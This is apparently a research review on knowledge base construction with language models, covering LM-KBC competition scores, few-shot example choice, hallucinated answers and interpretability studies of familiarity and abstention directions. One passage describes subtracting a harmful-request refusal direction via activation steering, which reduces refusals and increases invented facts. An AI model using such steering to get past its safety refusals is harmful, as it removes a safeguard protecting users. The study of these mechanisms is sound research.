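*Knowledge-centric Prompt Composition for Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test of similarity selection in the competition. They chose examples for GPT-3.5 in two ways. One used embeddings to find the training cases most similar to the question. The other followed a rule that took, for each relation, one case with the fewest answers, one with the most and three at random. The table shows the averages over 21 relations, with a third row for GPT-4, which they tested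 only with the rule.

| Model | Examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Similar to the question | 0.560 | 0.615 | 0.548 |
| GPT-3.5 | Fewest, most and three random | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4 | Fewest, most and three random | 0.713 | 0.689 | 0.674 |

Similar examples did worse on all three scores, which is unusual because they often raise accuracy on closed-book questions. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity. Four of the 21 relations, including place of death and parent company, allow empty answers. For these, a case with the fewest answers has none, so the rule put an empty example into every prompt, which selecting by similarity did not guarantee. The rule also guaranteed an example with a long list of answers, which could help with relations that have many answers.

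Empty examples alone could account for the result. A gap of 0.038 averaged over 21 relations adds up to about 0.8, so an improvement of 0.2 in each of those four relations would be enough. Li and colleagues report per-relation scores only for the rule, so readers can't tell which relations produced the gain. A fairer comparison would give both selectors the same number of empty examples.

Even though the rule guaranteed an example with an empty answer, the models still invented answers. For place of death, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.67 but an F1 of 0.50, because it named a place for 17 of the 100 people when the reference data had none. Over all four relations, with examples chosen by the same rule, GPT-3.5 recognized 69% of the questions with no answer and GPT-4 recognized 89%, so the number of invented answers can vary greatly between models given the same kind of prompt.

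### City of death in 2025

*LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports results for six relations and five competing systems, all using Qwen3-8B. For city of death, the official baseline had a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.65. ReWiSe, which won the competition and had the highest F1 on this relation, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. On these figures alone, ReWiSe seems to have eliminated most of the baseline's false answers with almost no loss of recall.

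Of the 100 test people, 57 or 58 have no city of death. The correct answers are private, but this number can be worked out from the scores. Each person with no city counts as a recall of 1, and the lowest average recall of any system was 0.58, so there are at most 58. The baseline had a recall of 0.65 but an F1 of 0.08, which is possible only if it named something for 57 people with no city, so there are at least 57.

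The best system in the competition had an F1 of 0.56 on this relation, slightly below the 0.57 or 0.58 that a program would have had by always returning an empty list.

The same arithmetic gives the number of replies of each type for each system. The table is calculated for 57 people with no city. If there are 58, every number in the last column is one lower. For each system, the first four numbers add up to 100.

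| System | Correct replies | Named a city where none exists | Named the wrong city | Empty although a city exists | Correct cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 8 | 57 | 35 | 0 | 8 |
| ReWiSe | 56 | 8 | 7 | 29 | 7 |
| Soft Thinking | 54 | 6 | 1 | 39 | 3 |
| Generate and judge | 52 | 6 | 3 | 39 | 1 |
| Self-RAG | 41 | 24 | 11 | 24 | 8 |
| Detailed prompts only | 9 | 57 | 34 | 0 | 9 |

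No system named more than nine correct cities, although 42 or 43 people had a city to name. ReWiSe named seven, one fewer than the baseline. Almost all of its lead comes from about 49 correct empty replies. It was still somewhat selective, naming a city for 14 of the 43 people who had one and 8 of the 57 who did not. Some of that selectivity could come from guessing who is dead, which a model may be able to do without knowing where they died.

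### Did the baseline use examples?

According to Albert-Roulhac, who developed ReWiSe with Amal Zouaq, the official baseline showed five solved questions about the same relation, drawn at random from the training set. It also included an instruction to type "None" if there was no answer. If half of the people in the training set have no city of death, only one city-of-death prompt in 32 would lack an example with an empty answer.

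The official scores are hard to reconcile with this description, because they include at most one correct empty reply. When Albert-Roulhac tested the described prompt on 100 other people, it scored 0.80 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.41 for F1. These scores imply 20 false cities, whereas the official run has 92 replies that count as false.

Kalo and colleagues describe the baseline as a set of prompt templates, some written as questions and some as fill-in-the-blank sentences. They do not mention solved examples, so the official run may have used none. Or the model may have replied "None" and the scoring program counted the word as a city. The system with detailed prompts only, which did not process the model's output further, has nearly the same scores. Without knowing the reason, we can't treat the rise in precision from 0.08 to 0.85 as evidence about examples or about ReWiSe's method.

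### What ReWiSe changed

ReWiSe shows the model how to reason about each relation as well as what to answer. Its developers first wrote 20 examples by hand. For city of death, the reasoning covers who the person was and whether they have died before naming a city. A larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then imitated these examples on the training questions, and the developers discarded any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B answered each test question 20 times, each time after five randomly chosen examples from this collection. For city of death, the final answer was the most frequent one, which could be "None".

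Albert-Roulhac tested the parts separately on the 100 validation people. The last column is 100 × (1 − precision). It is approximate for the third row because some replies named more than one city.

| Examples | Answers per question | Precision | Recall | F1 | False cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 20 |
| Answers only | 20, then a vote | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11 |
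| With reasoning | 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 40 |
| With reasoning | 20, then a vote | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 21 |

Voting roughly halved the number of false cities in both cases, possibly because guesses about an unfamiliar person scatter over several cities while votes for "None" accumulate. Reasoning roughly doubled the number of false cities, although it helped with most other relations and raised the overall average. The examples with reasoning came from a filtered collection, so their share of empty answers may also have differed, and this might explain the increase instead of the reasoning itself.

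One published example shows how reasoning can lead a model to guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Asked where Nicolae Martinescu died, Qwen3-8B described him in one attempt as a 20th-century Romanian historian. It reasoned that he had worked mainly in Romania, so Bucharest was the most likely city. In another attempt, it described him as a 19th-century writer who had died in exile in Paris. Of the 20 answers, six were Bucharest, five were "None", four were Paris, and the other five were all different. Bucharest was selected as the most common answer, and it was correct.

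This case, which Albert-Roulhac presents as a success for voting, is more like that of the forgotten Hungarian violinist who happens to have died in Budapest. The model did not identify Martinescu consistently, and in its first attempt it explicitly reasoned from his nationality to the capital. A correct guess of this kind scores the same as knowledge.

The filter has the same weakness, because it checks only the final answer. One example describes Jeroen Brouwers, a Dutch writer, as a civil servant and adds, "It is said that he was shot in Maastricht." The example passed because Brouwers did die in Maastricht. A model given this example learns the correct format, but also sees an invented biography that leads to a confident answer.

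### High precision without knowledge

On areas in square kilometers, the 2025 system that generated and judged its own answers had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.03. Every place in this part of the test has an area. The scores mean that the system gave the right area for three places and a wrong one for two, and returned nothing for the other 95. Its F1 was 0.03, compared with 0.24 for the baseline. (In the results table of Kalo and colleagues, the labels for this system and the one with detailed prompts only seem to have changed places, judging by their descriptions in the text.)

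On stadium capacities, the same system had a precision of 0.82 although it got none right. It returned nothing for 82 venues and a wrong number for the other 18. This also confirms that the scoring gave empty replies full precision.

Precision is still useful for counting false answers, and two false areas are better than the baseline's 76 if false entries do serious harm. But high precision does not show that a system's non-empty answers are reliable. The share of those answers that are correct is 3 out of 5 for areas and 0 out of 18 for capacities. A prompt whose examples led a model to give more empty answers would also raise the official precision, even if the model became no better at recognizing what it knew.

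### REAP and its check for an answer

In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) tested a direct way to prevent invented answers in the 2026 competition. Their system runs on Mistral-Small-24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters. A brief search found no other system from that year, and AKBC scheduled the workshop's presentations for October. Nguyen is one of the competition's organizers.

REAP does not choose examples by similarity. Each relation has a fixed pair, one with an answer and one without, which shows the model how to reason toward either result. For a city of death, the prompt asks the model to go through five steps:

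1. Check whether the person is alive, and note it if so.
2. Decide which person of that name the question means.
3. Recall the city or town of death.
4. Isolate the name of the place.
5. Return an empty list if the person is alive or the information is unavailable, and otherwise return the city.

Before naming the stock exchanges where a company trades, the model checks whether the company is private, a nonprofit or a subsidiary without its own listing. Bui and colleagues call such a check an empty-set gate. They removed it from the full system and measured F1 on the validation set.

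| Questions | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| City of death | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Stock exchange | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| All six relations | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The two relations together account for about 0.07 of the overall 0.08 drop, a loss equivalent to 33 of the 475 questions. Bui and colleagues attribute it to hallucinated answers to questions that have no answer.

This is better evidence than the 2025 baseline because the model and the questions stayed the same. It supports the idea that a model often names something because the prompt has not made it consider whether there is anything to name. However, Bui and colleagues do not say whether the empty example stayed in the prompt when they removed the check, so the effects of the instruction and the example cannot be separated. They also report only an overall F1 for each of the two relations. The net gain of 14 people on city of death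 could mean that the check prevented more than 14 invented answers but also suppressed some correct cities.

On the official test set, REAP had an F1 of 0.62 over all relations, compared with 0.30 for the organizers' baseline, a smaller Qwen model. On city of death, REAP scored 0.53. The organizers describe their 2026 data as a cleaned-up release, and it has the same relations and numbers of people as the 2025 data. If the people in the test set are also the same, returning an empty list for everyone would still have scored slightly higher than REAP on city of death.

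### Small venues with the capacity of large ones

REAP performed worst on the relation for the capacity of stadiums and other venues, with an F1 of 0.23. Bui and colleagues found that the model frequently confused a venue with a larger namesake in the same city. The prompt included an instruction to distinguish small local or university stadiums from national ones with similar names, along with plausible ranges of 1,000 to 35,000 seats for small venues and 35,000 to 100,000 for large ones.

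The model seems to have answered with the capacity of a well-known venue instead of the less familiar one in the question. The answer is plausible because it is the right type and belongs to a real place nearby. The examples are an unlikely source, since the same two preceded every question about capacity. The model could have recalled the larger venue because the names were similar.

So fixed examples do not prevent this kind of error. Examples chosen by similarity might make it worse by putting the larger venue and its capacity into the prompt, but REAP did not test that. A check for an empty answer does not help either, because the small venue does have a capacity and the model only lacks the number.

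### When an empty answer stands for ignorance

For a person's city of death, AKBC defines the correct answer as empty if the person is living or the reference data contains no city. An empty answer therefore differs from an abstention, although a model that has learned nothing about a person may earn a full point by returning an empty list.

Both ReWiSe and REAP encourage the model to answer the same way when a person is alive as when it has no information. One of ReWiSe's handwritten examples concerns the German photographer Konrad Rufus Müller. Its reasoning ends with "I don't have information suggesting that he has passed away", and its answer is "None". The developers justify this by noting that a death is permanent, so a model that has read about one can remember it. That inference is reasonable for a famous person, whose death would probably be in the training text, but a lack of information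 about an obscure person's death is little evidence that they are alive. REAP's last step likewise returns an empty list both for living people and for people the model has no information about.

For a knowledge base, this may be a good policy, since a missing entry usually does less harm than a false one. But it makes the scores a poor measure of abstention, because none of the systems had a separate reply for "I don't know". If the orchestral violinist who died in Szeged were among the test people, a model that didn't know the place of death would score zero for an empty reply, the same as for answering Budapest. It would score a full point for an empty reply about a living violinist it knew just as little about.

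The 2025 data could answer part of the question that the experiments on example choice left open. Kalo and colleagues chose the subjects so that roughly half were popular and half were little known, using measures such as the number of Wikidata statements about them, but published only combined scores. Separate scores would show whether the false cities, and the empty replies for people who did have a city, mostly concerned the little-known people. With about 50 people in each half, only large differences would be visible, because the margin of error at an F1 of 0.5 would be about 14 points in either direction.

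## Measurements inside the model: familiarity and abstention

An empty reply looks the same whether a model has learned that a violinist is alive or has learned nothing about him, but the computation behind it may differ. If a signal inside the model distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, the model could use it to abstain, and the examples in a prompt could strengthen or weaken the signal. Researchers have found such signals in several models and altered them to test their effects.

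### How researchers read and change an internal signal

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers update in sequence. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers for each token. Single numbers seldom mean much, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers whose values rise and fall with some property, such as whether the model recognizes a name.

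Researchers can find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled activations to distinguish, for example, familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. An even simpler method is to subtract the average activation for familiar subjects from the average for unfamiliar ones. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Researchers then check which texts activate a feature.

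A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it detects. To find out whether the model does use it, researchers change the activation while the model is running. For an activation x and a direction r of length 1, they can add the direction with strength m or remove it entirely:

```
add:     x' = x + m · r
remove:  x' = x − (x · r) r
```

Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for unfamiliar subjects and (1, 1) for familiar ones. The direction from familiar to unfamiliar, scaled to length 1, is then (1, 0). Adding it with a strength of 2 turns the familiar (1, 1) into (3, 1), so the later layers receive the average activation for an unfamiliar subject. If the model then declines to answer a question about a famous person, the direction affects abstention. Any large disturbance can change a model's output, so a careful study also tries random directions.

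### Features that mark an entity as known

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to search for signals of familiarity in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest, so this study also leaves out half-known subjects.

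They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. A few features were active almost only on one group across all four entity types, and those that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, on "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These features respond to whether the model recognizes a particular name, which can't be determined from the entity type alone.

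Ferrando and colleagues then altered the features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature. They saw similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

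They also found a likely mechanism for the effect. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and some of them move facts about the subject from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name even when the model knew the entity.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not had the training that teaches a chat model to decline. A base model can therefore represent that a name is unfamiliar and still continue the text with a guess. Ferrando and colleagues take the result as evidence that later training reuses signals already present. However, the changes they made were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the features may have less effect in an ordinary prompt.

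The model's own reports do not reliably reflect this signal. Gemma 2 2B still leaned toward "yes" when asked whether it was sure that it knew an unknown entity. Newer and larger models may report their familiarity more usefully. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, tested three such models on 300 complicated questions without search, after asking whether they were familiar with the entity from which each question had been built. Kimi-K3 answered 84% correctly when it had reported knowing the entity and 57% when it had not. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 44% and 36%. Reported familiarity was therefore an imperfect predictor of whether these models would answer correctly.

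### A default of declining

In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced how learned features influence one another in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It concluded that the model declines to answer by default and answers when something switches that default off.

When asked to name in one word the sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Features related to sport pushed it toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly toward apologizing. The conversational format activates these features, so they are active at the start of any exchange between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names add to their effect, and also seem to be active by default when a name appears.

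When the question named Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened these "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

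Familiarity with a person can switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined instead. The same error could occur with a violinist whose name the model recognizes but whose city it has not learned, because recognizing the name would stop it from declining and leave it to guess the city.

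Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the account is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were large compared with normal activity. The study also covers only a few prompts on one model.

When the researchers ran the same model without the conversational format and gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". A list of solved examples is closer to this kind of text than to a conversation. If a developer gives a model such a list as plain text, the default of declining may never become active, and there may be little abstention for the examples to weaken.

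### Swapping a real entity for an invented one

A direction calculated from two groups of questions can reflect any difference between the groups. If all the unanswerable questions concern obscure novels and all the answerable ones concern geography, the direction will partly represent the subject matter. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided this by taking questions about real entities and replacing only the entity with a fictional one of the same type. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became a question about the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*.

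They built matching pairs for two other reasons to abstain. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the release date of *Casino Royale* without giving the year that identifies the film. Others were harmful requests, paired with harmless ones of the same form. For each reason, they calculated a direction from the average difference over 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. They mainly used Qwen3-4B, with a smaller Llama model as a check. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention.

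Adding the direction for missing knowledge in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B abstain more often on fictional entities, and subtracting it made it abstain less. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions calculated from unmatched sets of questions had a consistently smaller effect, which suggests that matching the questions removed irrelevant differences.

Adding the direction also made the model abstain on questions about real entities that it should have answered. The direction therefore works more like a control for how readily the model abstains than like a detector of missing knowledge. The judge did not check whether the remaining answers were correct, so the experiment cannot show whether adding the direction at moderate strength would remove more false answers than true ones.

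### Do different kinds of abstention share a signal?

The directions partly carried over from one kind of abstention to another. For example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model initially wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall such a character. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named Emily Lacey, an actress who does not exist. A developer who used this method to make a model refuse fewer harmful requests could also make it invent more facts.

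Changing the direction for missing knowledge or the one for harmful requests affected all three kinds of abstention. Changing the direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention on missing knowledge but not on harmful requests. At the layers where each worked best, the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.19. That is far above the roughly 0 expected for unrelated directions in so many dimensions, but far below the 1 of a single shared direction.

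Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much closer alignment, with peak similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their 213 question sets used the same topic and form for both kinds of abstention, for example by asking for a fictional person's or a real person's phone number. They also kept only questions that all six models declined or answered as intended. Both choices probably made the directions more alike. Itai and colleagues kept questions regardless of what the model did, and compared directions from different layers.

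Even with this alignment, the signals were not interchangeable. Son and colleagues' probe trained on safety questions correctly sorted 80 to 86% of the knowledge questions, but one trained on knowledge questions correctly sorted only 58 to 63% of the safety questions. The team suggests that the model first commits to declining and that later layers add the reason. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports a partial overlap. Removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unsupported or impossible to answer for other reasons.

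A probe can also learn to detect the wording of an abstention rather than the reason for it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe that separated abstentions from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of the model's abstentions began with a phrase about its 2023 knowledge cutoff, and the probe had learned to predict this phrase. Such a probe could fail on a model that words its abstentions differently, even if both models internally represent the same lack of knowledge.

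*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced it, so a signal for abstention does not make abstention secure. The paper adds that a system that abstains whenever familiarity is low will leave more questions about little-known people unanswered, including some the model could have answered.

### Errors that rest on an association

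All these experiments compare known entities with unknown ones, but a model can also make errors about a subject it has learned a lot about. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two errors about birthplaces. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a strong association between him and the city. If it says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, its answer isn't based on anything it has learned about her.

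To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the answer changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and an unassociated error may still depend partly on the name. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

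The balance depended on how popular the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The table shows what percentage of LLaMA's answers were of each kind.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Highest group | 52 | 14 | 34 |

Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on little-known subjects and 29% of those on popular ones. An invented violinist belongs with the little-known subjects. An associated error is more likely with a musician about whom the model has learned something, such as a long career in Vienna, but not where he died.

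The internal signals that Cheang and colleagues tested separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, but associated errors poorly. The next table gives their scores for LLaMA as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
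| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The researchers attribute the difference to how the model produces each error. For both correct answers and associated errors, the model retrieves information from the subject's name, so the activations before the answer vary by subject. For unassociated errors, it retrieves little, so the activations depend mostly on the question's wording and resemble one another. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used attention to the name to sort the errors. But they found a similar pattern when they instead disrupted the activations at the name or before the answer.

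### What abstention training can and cannot reach

Cheang and colleagues then trained LLaMA to abstain on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

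The last two percentages are nearly equal, so after training the model was about as likely to abstain on an associated error as on a correct answer. It had learned to detect when it had little information about the subject, but this did not help it determine whether the information it did have was the right kind.

Even after training on associated errors, the model abstained on only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated errors have too little in common inside the model for it to learn a general rule from them. They tested only one training method, with 1,000 errors of each kind, so a larger or more varied set might work better.

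A model's confidence also fails to reveal many of its false answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes training models to abstain where their own probabilities are low, without telling them which answers are wrong. This worked about as well as training with labeled errors, but the models still answered 39% of all questions wrongly. In most of these cases (36% of all questions), their confidence was too high for the method to flag the error. The study did not check which errors came from association, so some of these confident answers may have had other causes.

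This suggests that few-shot examples pose two different risks. If examples lead a model to answer Budapest for Köveskáli, the error counts as unassociated under Cheang and colleagues' test, because the model would probably give the same answer with his name blocked. Training the model to abstain has a good chance of preventing such errors, unless the examples interfere with that training. If examples make a model favor Vienna for a musician it associates with Vienna, the same training would probably not prevent the error.

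### How examples may act inside a model

A leading idea is that the model condenses the examples into a signal that represents the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called this a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They recorded a model's activation after a few examples, such as fruits paired with their colors, and inserted it while the model processed a new word with no examples. The model then carried out the task on the new word. Other researchers call a similar signal a function vector. After the Budapest list, a task vector could represent "give the city of death" or something narrower, such as "answer Budapest".

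Work on factual recall suggests how such a signal could combine with knowledge. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes recall as a sum of separate contributions. Some parts of the model raise the scores of many things connected with the subject, and others raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation. For Johanna Martzy, the first group might raise "violin", "Hungarian" and "Glarus", and the second might raise "Budapest", "Vienna" and "Glarus", so only "Glarus" gains from both.

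These scores work like logarithms of probabilities, so adding them has the same effect as multiplying the prior by the evidence in the simple theory. Anthropic's study found a similar division in the support for "basketball", which came both from features specific to Michael Jordan and from a general route for naming a sport. When the researchers switched off the default for Batkin, only the general route remained.

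Examples may also change how much a model uses information it already has. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Their prompts described a hidden grid of fruits by listing a walk that moved from each fruit to a neighboring one, and the model had to name the fruit two steps away in a given direction. Adding solved puzzles with the fruits rearranged as examples raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 base models.

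Probes recovered the models' internal map of the grid about equally well with no examples and with 32, so the examples did not improve the map. They did change which directions in the activations encoded it. Erasing the map also hurt performance more when the prompt contained examples, which indicates that the models relied on it more.

The puzzle involves no stored facts, so it is only suggestive about recall. If recall works similarly, examples could make the model use more of what it has learned about a subject, contrary to an assumption of the simple theory. They could just as well increase or reduce the influence of the familiarity signal.

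### Do examples that always answer weaken abstention?

None of these studies both varies the solved examples and measures familiarity or abstention inside the model, and a brief search found no other that does. The claim that examples that always include an answer weaken the abstention signal is therefore a hypothesis. This could plausibly happen because a model that generates text from left to right processes the examples before it reaches the subject's name, so they can influence both how it represents the name and what it does afterward.

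A direct test could use matched pairs like those of Itai and colleagues, with a real musician in one question and an invented one in the other. It should also include musicians the model only partly knows, whom most of these studies leave out. Each question would be asked with no examples, with the uniform set, with the varied set, and with sets in which one example shows an empty answer or an abstention. The model would have to abstain on a fair number of the invented musicians when given no examples, since otherwise the test couldn't show whether examples weaken abstention.

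For each prompt, researchers would measure familiarity at the last token of the subject's name and the abstention signal just before the answer. They would also record the model's scores for the cities and for the words that begin an abstention. The results would help distinguish between possible explanations.

| Result after examples that always answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Invented names register as more familiar | The examples make the name look like one the model knows |
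| Familiarity is unchanged, but the abstention signal falls | The examples suppress the step from unfamiliarity to declining |
| Both signals are unchanged, but the cities' scores rise | The examples strengthen the guess until it outweighs the abstention |

The second row gives the strict form of the hypothesis. Confirming it would require raising the abstention signal back to the level it has without few-shot examples and finding that the model again declines to answer questions about invented musicians. The model should lose few correct answers about real musicians. If it abstained equally on both, the result would show only that the direction can force abstention, which earlier experiments have already shown.

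Matsutani and colleagues found that probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, although the information was present in both. In this design, a familiarity probe trained without examples could likewise give a low reading after five examples merely because the signal had moved. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train a separate probe for each kind of prompt and compare how well each separates real musicians from invented ones.

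Researchers would also need a control set of the same length, with answered questions on an unrelated topic such as the capitals of countries. If abstention fell just as much with these examples as with the musician examples, the cause would be the list format or the pattern of answering. A larger fall with the musician examples would suggest that their similarity to the subject also matters.

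## Tests of abstention and of prompt design

Measuring familiarity inside a model requires access to its activations, but a simpler experiment needs only the model's replies. Researchers permit abstention in the prompt, or demonstrate it in an example, and count how the replies change. These counts are easy to misread because a prompt that makes a model abstain more often will usually reduce its false answers, even if the model abstains at random.

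### Counting needless abstentions

Suppose a developer tests two prompts on 100 questions about where musicians died. The model has learned the answers to 60 of them. The other 40 involve musicians it has learned nothing about, some of them fictional. All five examples in prompt A have a city as the answer, while two of the five in prompt B have "I don't know".

| Result | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
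| Answerable, correct city | 54 | 46 |
| Answerable, wrong city | 4 | 2 |
| Answerable, abstained | 2 | 12 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 10 | 32 |
| Unanswerable, named a false city | 30 | 8 |

Precision and recall can describe abstentions as well as answers:

```
precision = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all abstentions
recall    = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions
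```

With prompt A, the model's abstentions have a precision of 10/12 (83%) and a recall of 10/40 (25%). With prompt B, their precision is 32/44 (73%) and their recall is 32/40 (80%). The model with prompt B declines most of the questions it should, but more than a quarter of its abstentions are needless.

A model that abstained on everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, the share of unanswerable questions in the test. Abstaining at random also gives a precision of about 40%, so the 73% precision in the example shows that the model abstains more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. F1 is 38% for prompt A, 76% for prompt B and 57% for abstaining on everything, so a model that never answers would beat prompt A on this measure.

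Switching from A to B removes 24 wrong answers and loses 8 correct ones. A has the higher ordinary accuracy, 54 to 46, but B scores better if each wrong answer loses more than a third of a point. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold above 25% under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The better prompt therefore depends on how much harm it does to name a false city, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

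### A hint in the instructions or in an example

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) is the main source for a direct experimental comparison of ways to introduce abstention. Its questions came with a passage of text, so the model had to recognize that the answer was missing from the passage rather than from its own memory, as it would in a closed-book test.

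The tests covered three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, and three question sets. SQuAD has questions about a single paragraph, Natural Questions has questions from Google searches, and MuSiQue has questions that require several facts. Some prompts included a hint in the instructions, such as to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. Others included two solved examples, where either both had answers or one was marked "unanswerable". The table gives the F1 score for abstention, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two of the models.

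| Prompt | Flan-T5, SQuAD | Flan-T5, Natural Questions | Flan-T5, MuSiQue | OPT-IML, SQuAD | OPT-IML, Natural Questions | OPT-IML, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no hint | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| No examples, hint in instructions | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |
| Two answered examples, no hint | 52.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Two answered examples, hint in instructions | 91.1 | 85.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 81.9 | 14.1 |
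| One unanswerable example, no hint in instructions | 88.7 | 81.9 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 61.0 | 8.4 |
| One unanswerable example, hint in instructions | 91.2 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 27.5 |

An instruction worked better than an unanswerable example in every column. Adding the example to the instruction made almost no difference to Flan-T5 but helped OPT-IML. Flan-UL2, the third model, behaved much like Flan-T5.

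The results for OPT-IML fit the suspicion that examples which always have an answer discourage abstention. Without a hint, adding two answered examples cut its score on SQuAD from 43.9 to 10.0. On MuSiQue, it scored 54.1 with the instruction alone but 14.1 when two answered examples followed the instruction. The two Flan models, however, improved with answered examples when there was no hint, by 15 to 21 points on SQuAD and by about 3 to 8 points on the other two sets. Answered examples therefore clearly discouraged abstention in only one of the three models, and the experiment does not explain why that model differs.

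About 69% of the questions in the Natural Questions test had no answer, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score 81.6. The models did not do that, since they answered many of the answerable questions correctly, but a score of 85 does not indicate near-perfect judgment.

The hints also lowered two models' scores on answerable questions. With two examples, Flan-T5 gave an exactly correct answer to 66.3% of the answerable Natural Questions without a hint and to 55.5% with both kinds of hint. OPT-IML's score on answerable SQuAD questions fell from 83.0% to 69.6%. Flan-UL2's scores barely fell on either set. Slobodkin and colleagues did not report the drop separately for the instruction and the example, so we can't tell which lowered scores more.

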